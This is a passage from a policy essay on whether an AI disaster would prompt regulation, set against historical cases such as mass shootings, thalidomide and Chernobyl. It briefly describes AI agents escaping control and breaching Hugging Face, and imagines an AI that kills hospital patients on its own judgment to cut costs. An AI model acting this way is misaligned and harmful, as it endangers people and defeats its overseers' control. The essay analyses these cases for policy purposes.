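The largest ratio is among the least reliable, because the data include only 38 food shortages and the networks covered about one of them. But the ranking of disaster types makes sense, since earthquakes and eruptions are sudden and easy to film, while famines and epidemics build up slowly.

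Ten times as many deaths raised the chance that the networks would cover a disaster by only about ten percentage points. A disaster in Europe was about 21 points more likely to be covered than a similar one in Africa, so location made more difference than a tenfold increase in deaths. Ten times as many people injured, made homeless or otherwise affected raised the chance by only three points.

These figures come from American television before social media, but newer evidence is consistent with them. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of deaths, and that foreign media favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts.

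### The same 120 deaths, together or apart

Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of American news coverage. By that estimate, an AI failure that killed 120 people in one European country in a single day would be more likely to get American coverage than similar failures that killed 120 people in 12 African countries over a year, ten each month.

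Each African incident would therefore need 5,400 deaths (120 × 45) to match the European one. All 12 together would need 64,800, or 540 times the original 120. Given the published error in the regional estimate, the ratio of 45 could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 190, so the 540 could be anywhere from about 130 to 2,200.

The networks covered 4% of African disasters. At that rate, there would still be a nearly 40% chance that at least one of the 12 African incidents made the news. But viewers would hear about an accident that killed ten people, and nobody would see a pattern that had killed 120 until someone connected that accident with the other 11.

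The example uses figures for floods and earthquakes because the study left out technological accidents. The study also covered only countries that had received American relief at least once, so "Europe" here leaves out some of the richest countries. An accident inside the United States would presumably get more American coverage than either scenario, but the study does not show how much more.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

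Declaring a disaster is a small decision. During most of the period, an ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring one, and few people objected. New restrictions on a product face organised opposition, so gun laws are a better guide to what a visible disaster can achieve despite it.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 American states between 1990 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners of the attacker, and had no link to gangs or other crime. They compared how gun legislation changed in states after a mass shooting with how it changed in states that had not had one.

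Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra found that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death in the shooting raised the number of bills by about 2.3%. They also estimated that about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides have as much effect on bills as one death in a mass shooting, though they call this figure imprecise, partly because the two kinds of shooting have different victims. In slides on the same research, they count 940 deaths in public mass shootings among 856,897 American gun deaths from 1989 to 2014, about one in 900.

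Although mass shootings were followed by more gun bills, the number of new laws tightening gun rules increased significantly only after shootings that killed ten or more people. That result rests on 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun rules rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. Democratic legislatures showed no significant change in either direction. Luca and colleagues left out nearly half the laws when judging direction because the two people who classified each law disagreed.

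Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within a month the Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class. Supporters could defend both the restrictions and the arming of teachers as ways to protect schoolchildren.

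Publicity seems to explain part of the effect. An hour of gun-related evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings also got more coverage, so the effects of deaths and publicity are hard to separate. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2024) found that highly publicised shootings led to more internet searches, petitions and political donations, while shootings that got little publicity had little or no effect.

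Who the victims are can raise coverage far above what the death toll would suggest. The 2011 attack on a meeting held by Representative Gabrielle Giffords killed six people and was one of the five most covered shootings in Luca and colleagues' data. The 1991 shooting at a cafeteria in Killeen, Texas, was not in the top five, although the gunman killed 23 people. Suzanna Hupp, whose parents died there, campaigned for the right to carry a concealed handgun, which Texas granted in 1995.

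### Sandy Hook, Dunblane and Port Arthur

The researchers measured only how states responded to shootings within their own borders, so they could not tell how a shooting affects national law. The best way to judge that is to compare countries. The lag in the table ends on the date of the political agreement, the rule or the first new law.

| Shooting | People killed | National response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
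| Dunblane, Scotland, March 1996 | 17 | Ban on most handguns, soon extended to nearly all | Under a year |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | Ban on most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, with a compulsory buyback | 12 days |
| Sandy Hook, Connecticut, December 2012 | 26 | No new federal gun law | None |
| Las Vegas, Nevada, October 2017 | 60 | Ban on bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster; the Supreme Court struck it down in 2024 | 14 months |
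| Uvalde, Texas, May 2022 | 21 | Extra checks on buyers under 21 and money for state programmes | One month |

At both Dunblane and Sandy Hook, a man with legally bought guns killed young children at their primary school, and the whole country saw the aftermath. Sandy Hook had more victims and was one of the most covered shootings of its time. Yet Britain banned handguns after Dunblane, while the US Senate could not even pass a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers after Sandy Hook. In April 2013 the proposal won 54 of the 60 votes it needed to overcome a filibuster.

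The Senate's rules were one obstacle, and the Republican majority in the House would have been another. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2008 that the Constitution protects a right to keep a handgun at home, which prevented a British-style ban. About three in ten American adults own a gun, whereas fewer than 60,000 people in Britain held handguns legally in 1996. American gun owners were also better organised than their opponents. Luca and colleagues cite research finding that gun-control groups together had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership.

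In Australia, John Howard had just won a large majority, and a national committee had recommended uniform gun laws six years earlier. Backing such laws was a real political risk for Howard, whose conservative coalition had many rural voters, but the opposition supported him.

New York and Connecticut passed much stricter gun laws within four months of Sandy Hook. More than 400 cities and towns in 20 states later passed resolutions against enforcing new restrictions of this kind, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In the same article, Poliquin says that gun-control groups had become better organised and would have specific policies ready after each new shooting. The modest federal law that followed Uvalde fits his prediction.

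Politicians also gain little from preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. After an accident, an official can therefore expect more credit for helping the victims than for a rule that might prevent the next one.

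### Road deaths and reactor accidents

Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that led to the aircraft's grounding killed as many people as die on American roads in just over three days. Governments regulate cars and license drivers, but no country has responded to its road deaths by taking cars off the road. The United States had no national safety standards for new cars until 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year.

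Road deaths happen a few at a time, and people usually blame a driver instead of the technology. Nearly everyone also depends on cars, so a strict limit on driving would hurt the voters it was meant to protect.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or frightening they were. Two broad factors accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. Hazards scored high on "dread" if they seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and high on "unknown risk" if they seemed new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

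In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Risk experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The experts' judgments closely followed how many people each hazard killed in a year, and the public's did not.

Slovic argued that people also treat an accident as a signal of what might happen next. A train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people think they understand how trains fail. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory suggests that the experts may have misjudged the whole technology. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but by Eisensee and Strömberg's measure it was the biggest television story of 1979, ahead of any day of the Iran hostage crisis.

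An AI agent that escaped its developer's control would probably alarm people the way a reactor accident does, since even its makers might be unable to explain it. A chatbot that gave fatally bad medical advice might seem more like a car, a familiar product that sometimes kills people who misuse it. As more people use AI every day, more of its failures may look ordinary. Alarm alone is not enough to produce a law, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

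### Disasters that changed nothing

Histories of regulation are full of disasters that led to new laws, because historians seldom ask why a law did not pass. Port Arthur is famous partly for the laws that followed it. Far fewer people outside Australia remember the three massacres in Melbourne and Sydney between 1987 and 1991, which together killed 22 people and did not lead to uniform national gun laws.

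Disasters seem to bring change much less reliably when researchers count every event than when they study only the famous cases, which all brought change. Luca and colleagues estimated that a mass shooting raised the total number of gun laws a state enacted by about 9%, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The more than 200 steamboat explosions up to 1848 led to only one weak law. Most of those explosions were small, so counting them all exaggerates how often a large disaster fails to bring a law.

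The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). It draws on reports in which 85 countries rated 22 aspects of their own disaster policies from 1 to 5, and compares changes in those ratings with the number and severity of natural disasters. Countries whose recent disasters had been worse than usual improved their policies no more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

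In the same data, 63 of the 85 countries reported better policies over the period, whether or not they had suffered unusually bad disasters. Someone who picked a random disaster and looked for an improvement a few years later would usually find one, and could easily conclude that the disaster caused it.

The study may also miss important changes. Japan reported no overall improvement after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but it shut down all its nuclear reactors, a change the ratings did not measure. Governments may have rated themselves generously. The finding is good evidence that an average disaster changes little, but weaker evidence about rare disasters that shock a whole country.

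Lists of famous disasters that led to new laws leave out the disasters that didn't, and there is no single correction for this bias. If one in five disasters of a certain size led to a new law, such a list would include only that one, and its readers would overestimate the chance fivefold. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide therefore show that a disaster of that size can lead to licensing, but not that it usually does. Nobody has compiled the full list of comparable disasters needed to calculate the real rate for halts or licensing.

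### Which AI deaths would count for more?

An AI accident would probably get the strongest response from Washington if it killed Americans whom nobody could blame for their own deaths. Children are the clearest example, and the suicides of two teenagers did more to change California law than larger harms did elsewhere. But Sandy Hook shows that even the deaths of 20 small children may not overcome organised opposition. Coverage of the Giffords shooting suggests that prominent victims could matter too.

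Some AI incidents may be hard to photograph or film. If AI agents shut down the computers of several hundred hospitals, some patients would die because ambulances went elsewhere or treatment came late. Many of these deaths would look natural, and researchers might need months to estimate the total. Even if the attack killed thousands, news coverage could resemble that of an epidemic more than that of an earthquake. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, it might kill 50 people and get much more attention, because news crews could film the fire and the victims' names would be known by the next day.

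Pace also matters, because a hundred deaths in one afternoon are a single large story. Several accidents close together could also reinforce one another. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered another of the same kind, on a different continent, in the previous three days. They had expected audiences and journalists to tire of disasters. Over months or years, frequent events may still stop attracting attention, as Birkland suggests.

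The exact ratios from these studies are not a reliable guide to AI, because they measure coverage of natural disasters and bills about guns. Americans had taken sides on guns long before most of the shootings. Views on AI are less settled, and both parties are divided over it, so a visible accident might change more minds. It might also lead to looser rules, as mass shootings did in Republican states, if companies argue that defenders need less restricted models, as Hugging Face's chief executive did.

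Government action also doesn't always require public attention. If officials are alarmed themselves, as they were by Mythos, that may be enough for them to use existing powers, but a new law usually requires voters to be alarmed too.

The effect of competing news is the result most likely to apply to AI, because it depends on how much attention people have and not on the kind of disaster. If the Olympics could triple the number of deaths a foreign disaster needed to get American help, a war or a presidential election could raise the number needed for an AI accident in the same week to prompt a government response by just as much.

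## How clear must it be that AI was the cause?

A disaster can dominate the news and still leave officials unsure what to blame. Blaming AI for one takes three links:

- involvement: AI played a material part in what happened
- necessity: the harm would not have happened without AI
- shared fault: the problem lies in a class of AI systems, and not only in one user or one product

Each link needs different evidence. The same links apply to other technologies, and the strongest responses have usually depended on all of them.

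| What officials could show | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Summons or inquiry | Tumbler Ridge, 2026 |
| Involvement, with a plausible claim of necessity | Rules on how a product must behave | Sewell Setzer's death and SB 243 |
| Involvement and necessity | Suspension of one product | Cruise, 2023 |
| Involvement and necessity, with a reasonable suspicion of shared fault | Halt to a whole class | All polio vaccine, 1955 |
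| Involvement, necessity and shared fault | Licensing | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937–38 |

A halt needs some evidence that other products might have the same defect, while licensing can rest on evidence that other companies could make the same mistake. The surgeon general suspended all polio vaccination because other manufacturers' vaccine might have had the same defect as Cutter's. After Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress acted because any company could have sold an untested medicine, even though nobody thought other medicines contained the same poison.

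Nationalization doesn't fit this pattern, because it has seldom depended on whether the rest of an industry was at fault. The export controls of June 2026 don't fit it either, because officials only had to point to what a model could do.

### How doctors traced thalidomide

Between May 4 and June 8, 1961, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with rare and severe malformations, and all three died. The medical superintendent had noticed that the hospital's rate of malformations was triple the national average. He had marked the mothers' addresses on a map, but kept the map secret because some addresses clustered around a nuclear reactor. McBride wondered about the reactor too, until patient records showed that he had given each mother thalidomide for nausea.

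The distributor's local sales manager thought this theory was preposterous. McBride wanted to test it on animals, but the superintendent had the drug removed from the hospital pharmacy without waiting for the results, according to EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*.

In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had been interviewing affected families for months. Many did not mention thalidomide, and one mother at first forgot she had taken it. On November 11 and 12, two families in a row named the drug. Lenz telephoned its maker, Grünenthal, on November 15 and asked the company to withdraw it. Nine days later he told the company and health officials that he could not call the case definitively proven but that there could be no reasonable doubt. Grünenthal agreed only to a warning label. On November 26 a newspaper reported the suspicion, and the company withdrew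 the drug within hours, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

Thalidomide had been on sale for about four years by then, but doctors found the cause within months of looking for it. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical research, attributes this to how striking and rare the defect was. A drug that caused the same number of extra heart attacks might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

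The evidence that the drug was the cause had been enough to stop sales in 1961, but lawyers were still disputing it seven years later, when prosecutors put Grünenthal's executives on trial. Lenz showed the court that the number of malformed babies had followed sales of the drug with a delay of eight months. He had also ruled out X-rays and nuclear fallout. TIME reported that the defence replied that statistics could not prove causation while nobody knew how the drug worked inside the body.

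### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government at first said nothing. Two days later, employees leaving Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, set off radiation alarms at the gates after walking across open ground, but radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal.

Sweden's radiation authority heard about the alarm at around 10 a.m. The country's defence research institute already had a network of air filters for detecting secret nuclear tests. The mixture of radioactive substances in the Stockholm filter pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the researchers had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

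Frigyes Reisch, who worked on the problem at Sweden's nuclear inspectorate that day, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that the conclusion was hard to reach. Swedish politicians had only debated the harm their own reactors might do to neighbouring countries. Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

Five months later, at a special session on September 24–26, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and a second convention on emergency assistance. Clear attribution helped, but so did having an existing agency that employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers and already included the Soviet Union as a member. The conventions were also modest, since they dealt with warnings and help after an accident and did not restrict any reactor.

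Good evidence about one accident doesn't settle how far to generalize from it. Countries that agreed on what had happened at Chernobyl disagreed about whether other reactors shared the fault. About 20 years later, Russia and Lithuania were still running 12 reactors of the same design, after safety improvements. Italy had no reactors of that design, but it voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and had closed all its plants by 1990.

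### The dispute over COVID-19

An expert group convened by the WHO concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, in which the virus passed to people from bats, either directly or through another animal. But China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said the theory of a laboratory leak "could not be investigated, or excluded", according to RTÉ. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the argument intensified again in July 2026, when diaries by Anthony Fauci, a leading US official during the pandemic, were released.

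The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. The agreement is legally binding, but it has no enforcement body and the United States is not taking part. Governments were still negotiating its system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them in November 2026. They hope to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

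Doubts about the origin of the virus explain only part of this delay. Rich and poor countries disagreed about access to vaccines, and relations between the United States and China were bad. Countries also do not need to agree on the origin to sign a treaty on preparing for pandemics, since they need vaccines wherever a virus comes from. A treaty that let inspectors into laboratories would have depended much more on proof of a leak.

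### Why an AI-assisted pandemic might never be traced

A pandemic started with AI's help would be even harder to trace than COVID-19. Investigators would have to show that someone released the pathogen, find that person, and then work out what an AI model had contributed. The pathogen's genome might contain signs of engineering, but it couldn't be used to identify who or what suggested the changes. If a chatbot had only helped the attacker grow a natural virus or fix a failed experiment, the genome would contain no trace of that help.

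Finding the culprit can take years even when an attack is obviously deliberate. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

The best evidence of involvement would be the AI provider's records, which could show what a user asked, how the model answered and whether a safeguard was triggered. These records are most useful when investigators already have a suspect. Police quickly found the Las Vegas bomber's questions to ChatGPT, but they knew who he was. Without a suspect, investigators would have to search an enormous number of conversations, which after a biological attack would include those of biologists asking similar questions for good reasons.

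Records of an attacker's conversations with an AI might not exist. Providers delete many conversations after a set period, and may keep dangerous ones longer only if a filter flags them. A filter that failed to stop an attacker could easily have failed to flag the conversation too. An attacker could also spread questions over several accounts and companies, or run a freely downloadable model on a private computer, which would leave no provider with a record. A company that did find the conversation might be tempted not to disclose it.

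Even a complete transcript could show that the model gave correct advice, but not that the attacker would have failed without it. Researchers could give a similar but harmless task to people with comparable training, some with the model and some without. This would give an estimate of how much the model helped, but the company's lawyers could attack it much as Grünenthal's lawyers attacked Lenz's statistics.

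### Cyberattacks and runaway agents

Cyberattacks are easier to trace because they leave evidence on the victim's computers, including the attacker's code and the time of each command. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the code changed so quickly that AI agents were almost certainly writing it. Sometimes the AI provider sees the attack directly, as Anthropic did in 2025. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately confirm whether AI had played a part.

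As hackers come to use AI for nearly everything, it will be easy to show that AI was involved in an attack, but this will be weaker evidence that AI was the cause. The argument will then be about whether the attackers could have done it without AI. Criminals halted Colonial Pipeline's fuel deliveries in 2021 without AI agents, so after a similar attack, a company could plausibly say that its model had only saved the attackers some time. That defence would be much harder to believe if a small group with little experience attacked hundreds of utilities at once.

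AI is easiest to identify as the cause when an agent runs out of control, because no human attacker shares the blame. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own records showed within days that AI was involved and that the breach would not have happened without it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, which was some evidence that the fault was not unique to OpenAI.

But Hugging Face could not identify the agents' maker on its own. Sweden could trace Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet help because it had air filters and weather data. Victims of an AI agent have no equally reliable way to identify its developer. If the developer kept quiet, or someone was running a stolen copy of the model on rented servers, victims might know only that some AI system was responsible. That could cause alarm about AI in general, but officials would not know which product to suspend.

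### Is it enough for people to believe that AI was the cause?

One could argue that establishing the cause doesn't matter much, because governments act on what people believe. Mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, which had nothing to do with the disease. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide because of a newspaper report, while still disputing the science.

American policy on gain-of-function research is a harder test, because the cause of COVID-19 remains in dispute. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, although the WHO's experts had not found enough evidence to say so. In May 2025, the US government suspended its funding for gain-of-function experiments. Blaming the pandemic on a laboratory leak seems to have been enough to bring about a restriction, even without proof.

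The restriction was limited, though, and came more than five years after the outbreak. Many Americans had believed in a lab leak for years, but the suspension came only when people who shared that belief ran the executive branch and could withhold the money without a new law. The federal government had also paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, after laboratory accidents that caused no outbreak, so the belief about COVID-19 may not have been necessary.

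People who already have the power to act can therefore do so because they believe AI was the cause, even without proof, especially if the measure is easy to reverse. Belief is a weaker basis for a licensing law, because opponents can use the remaining doubt to delay a vote. A halt to a whole class of AI would also have to survive in court, where judges may ask for reasons, as in the deepwater drilling case.

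### Who could establish the cause in late 2026?

The European Union has the strongest powers to investigate an accident involving a general-purpose model. Its voluntary code of practice asks providers to analyse the root cause of the serious incidents they must report. The Commission can also demand documents and test models itself, if necessary with access to their source code. These powers could establish that a model was involved, and tests of several companies' models could reveal a shared fault. But the disputed exemption for research might prevent the Commission from investigating an accident during internal testing.

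California's SB 53 requires incident reports but doesn't give the state its own power to inspect the model afterwards. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so officials could learn the cause of an accident without the public finding out.

Congress has not created an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can subpoena documents, police can seek warrants for chat records, and families can obtain evidence by suing. These powers work best when the victim and the company are known. They are also meant to establish whether someone broke the law, and that may not explain why a model failed or whether other models would fail the same way.

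Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a system closer to those for aviation and nuclear power. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to make a case, with evidence, that the model did not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened that case within 24 hours. A federal agency could examine the model, find the root cause and make every relevant company fix the same weakness, which would deal with shared fault directly. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

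Ortega also notes that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. Investigators would have to rely mainly on testing the model's behaviour. Unlike Lenz, who could not repeat a pregnancy, they could at least run the same model again under similar conditions if the company had kept that version and a record of what it was doing.

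## Would an AI disaster bring restraint at all?

Even if investigators proved that AI had caused a disaster, a government might respond by developing AI faster. People who want to halt work on frontier models disagree about whether a disaster would help their cause, and some expect it to do more harm than good.

### Waiting for a Chernobyl

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting on the dangers of AI, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The chief executive of one AI company, whom Russell did not name, had told him privately that such a disaster was the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". Russell wanted governments to act sooner, and told the news agency AFP that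 letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives was "a total dereliction of duty", Fortune (2026) reported.

Chernobyl is a doubtful precedent for this hope, because the treaties that followed it did not restrict any reactor. The executive's remark is also somewhat suspect, because a company that expects regulation only after a disaster has an excuse to carry on until then.

*Preparing for a warning shot* claims more modestly that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. Congress discussed such measures after the Hugging Face breach. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing dates from 2025, so the discussion had begun without such an incident.

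### Soares on the lesson of COVID-19

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, treated the pandemic as practice for dealing with AI. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to campaign for a ban on gain-of-function research. He expected this to be far easier than restraining AI, since few researchers wanted to do the experiments and little money depended on them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he concluded that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

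Readers of Soares's post objected that one failure, after COVID-19, proves little. They said governments had acted strongly after September 11, and had prepared for the Y2K computer bug and begun tracking asteroids without waiting for a catastrophe. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. That reply bases the case for pessimism more on the difficulty of AI than on what happened after COVID-19.

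Soares also wrote before the United States suspended its funding for gain-of-function experiments in 2025. The suspension shows that a response can come after campaigners have given up on it, although a five-year delay might be far too long for AI.

By then Soares was slightly more hopeful about AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggest that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Their precedent is the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A ban on superintelligence would likewise need people in government who wanted one before the disaster.

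### Elmore on preparing the public

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a disaster works as a warning only for people who are ready to understand it. They must already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and it must suggest something they can do. She gives her own reaction to the release of ChatGPT as an example. She had studied arguments about whether computers could ever master language, so when one did, she left her job in another field and set up the group within months.

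Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some who accept the finding argue about end-of-life care instead of AI.

Elmore's theory is hard to test, because she can blame any failed warning on poor preparation. Most Americans knew little about drug testing in 1962, yet thalidomide alarmed them at once. But they only had to accept that the drug was dangerous. Elmore wants people to conclude from an accident with a fairly weak AI system that a stronger one could kill everybody, which takes much more explaining.

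### The case that no disaster is needed

One writer argued in August 2026 that comparisons with earlier technologies are misleading. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a poisoned medicine before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but an uncontrolled AI could kill them along with everyone else. The writer argued that once politicians realise this, they should treat the danger as seriously as a possible war. The writer also reported that concern about AI had grown very fast since the start of the year, and thought that job losses or smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face breach could build enough support for action.

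Leaders who fear a technology may want to control it themselves before they want to stop it. The writer's best comparison is with nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive these could be before anyone had exploded one, but the American government responded by racing to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on the details, and each built thousands of warheads.

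A reader of the August argument doubted that leaders would reason their way to fear, since most people form such beliefs emotionally. The reader thought a vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster. The film *The China Syndrome* gives that idea weak support.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning

The 2026 essay in favour of an immediate halt breaks the problem into eight criteria and applies them to a pandemic started with AI's help, several military uses of AI, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The table summarizes the reasoning behind the essay's grades.

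| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic | Military uses | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Plausible | Some are already happening | Plausible; AI has already carried out cyberattacks |
| Timely | There is still time to respond | Doubtful; the crisis could use up the time left | New drone software could come early | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes for armed robots, less so for secret systems | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
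| Sudden | The shock comes all at once | Yes | Doubtful; armies adopt AI gradually | Doubtful; attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It surprises its audience | Yes | Only if abilities leap ahead | Only if the damage or AI's role is surprising |
| Attributed | People blame AI, rightly or wrongly | Doubtful | Blame may fall on robot makers or the police | Probably; AI's involvement is fairly easy to detect |
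| Backlash | It turns people against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful; people may want more AI for defence |
| Response available | A policy is ready and has well-placed supporters | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

The essay leaves the last criterion, which resembles Kingdon's policy stream, ungraded because it depends little on the kind of event.

A pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never trace it to AI. An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI but less shocking, because most skilled attackers now use AI and its involvement would surprise few people.

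Backlash is the weakest point in all three cases. As the military examples show, people horrified by footage of armed robots may still want their own army to have them. About 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which helps the armed forces find targets, and adding language models made it about five times faster. Ukraine has captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines, and its General Staff credits robots with reducing its soldiers' casualties by up to 30%.

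The criteria are a useful checklist, but earlier cases suggest that a strong response does not need all of them. Thalidomide's harm was not sudden, radio did not cause the *Titanic* disaster, and the export controls of June 2026 followed no visible harm. The essay also sets a high standard for success, because its goal is a halt to frontier development, and an event that fails by that standard could still bring licensing.

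### When defenders ask for more AI

A disaster can create demand for the technology that caused it. After Anthropic caught attackers using its coding agent in 2025, it argued publicly that it should go on developing and releasing such models because the abilities the attackers had misused were also crucial for defence.

Hugging Face made a similar argument after American models refused to help analyse a breach of its systems. Its staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). David Sacks, who had defended the June controls on Anthropic, then wrote that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform was "only making ourselves less competitive".

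Within two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open AI tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that in the same week Sam Altman was in Washington to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, which had just taken part in the breach.

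Defenders could not use the best American tools in an emergency, which is a reason to give trusted defenders special access but a much weaker reason to remove limits for everyone. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma, complained that no frontier developer offered verified access for people responding to an attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that she also wanted responders to keep a vetted model of their own as a backup. Neither measure would require a developer to train a more capable model.

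Ordinary precautions can also defeat an attack that uses AI. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators about an AI system that guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

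A pandemic could produce the same demand on a larger scale. Soares and Yudkowsky think that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might insist on rushing to build better AI for medical defence. The companies might also argue that the terrorist had fooled the model because it was not intelligent enough, and that the solution was a more intelligent model.

### When people blame a foreign enemy

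If a hostile state used AI to shut down American power stations, many Americans would blame the state and pay little attention to the AI. The attack would probably come during a wider crisis or war, when the government would want every military advantage. Even a perfectly attributed attack might then lead to faster AI development.

The Hugging Face breach could not follow this pattern, because an American company's models had attacked another American company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese model helped with the defence. For five days, though, Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent was responsible. If the agents had turned out to be Chinese, American politicians might have drawn a very different lesson from the same damage.

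### When a pause would help a rival

Senators discussed the breach at a hearing on September 30, 2026, and soon turned to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that controls the internet as tightly as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked, Liu reported.

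Gallego's objection is good, but it addresses only half of the argument. China might strictly control how people use AI and still train more powerful models. The United States and China would need a way to check on each other before either could safely rely on a pause, and the agreement between Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers does not provide one.

A disaster would not by itself remove the argument that restraint would let China overtake the United States. An accident in the United States could even strengthen that argument, if Americans feared that China would pull ahead while they investigated. The argument would weaken if officials in both countries concluded that a similar accident could happen to them.

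### Sceptics of AI danger

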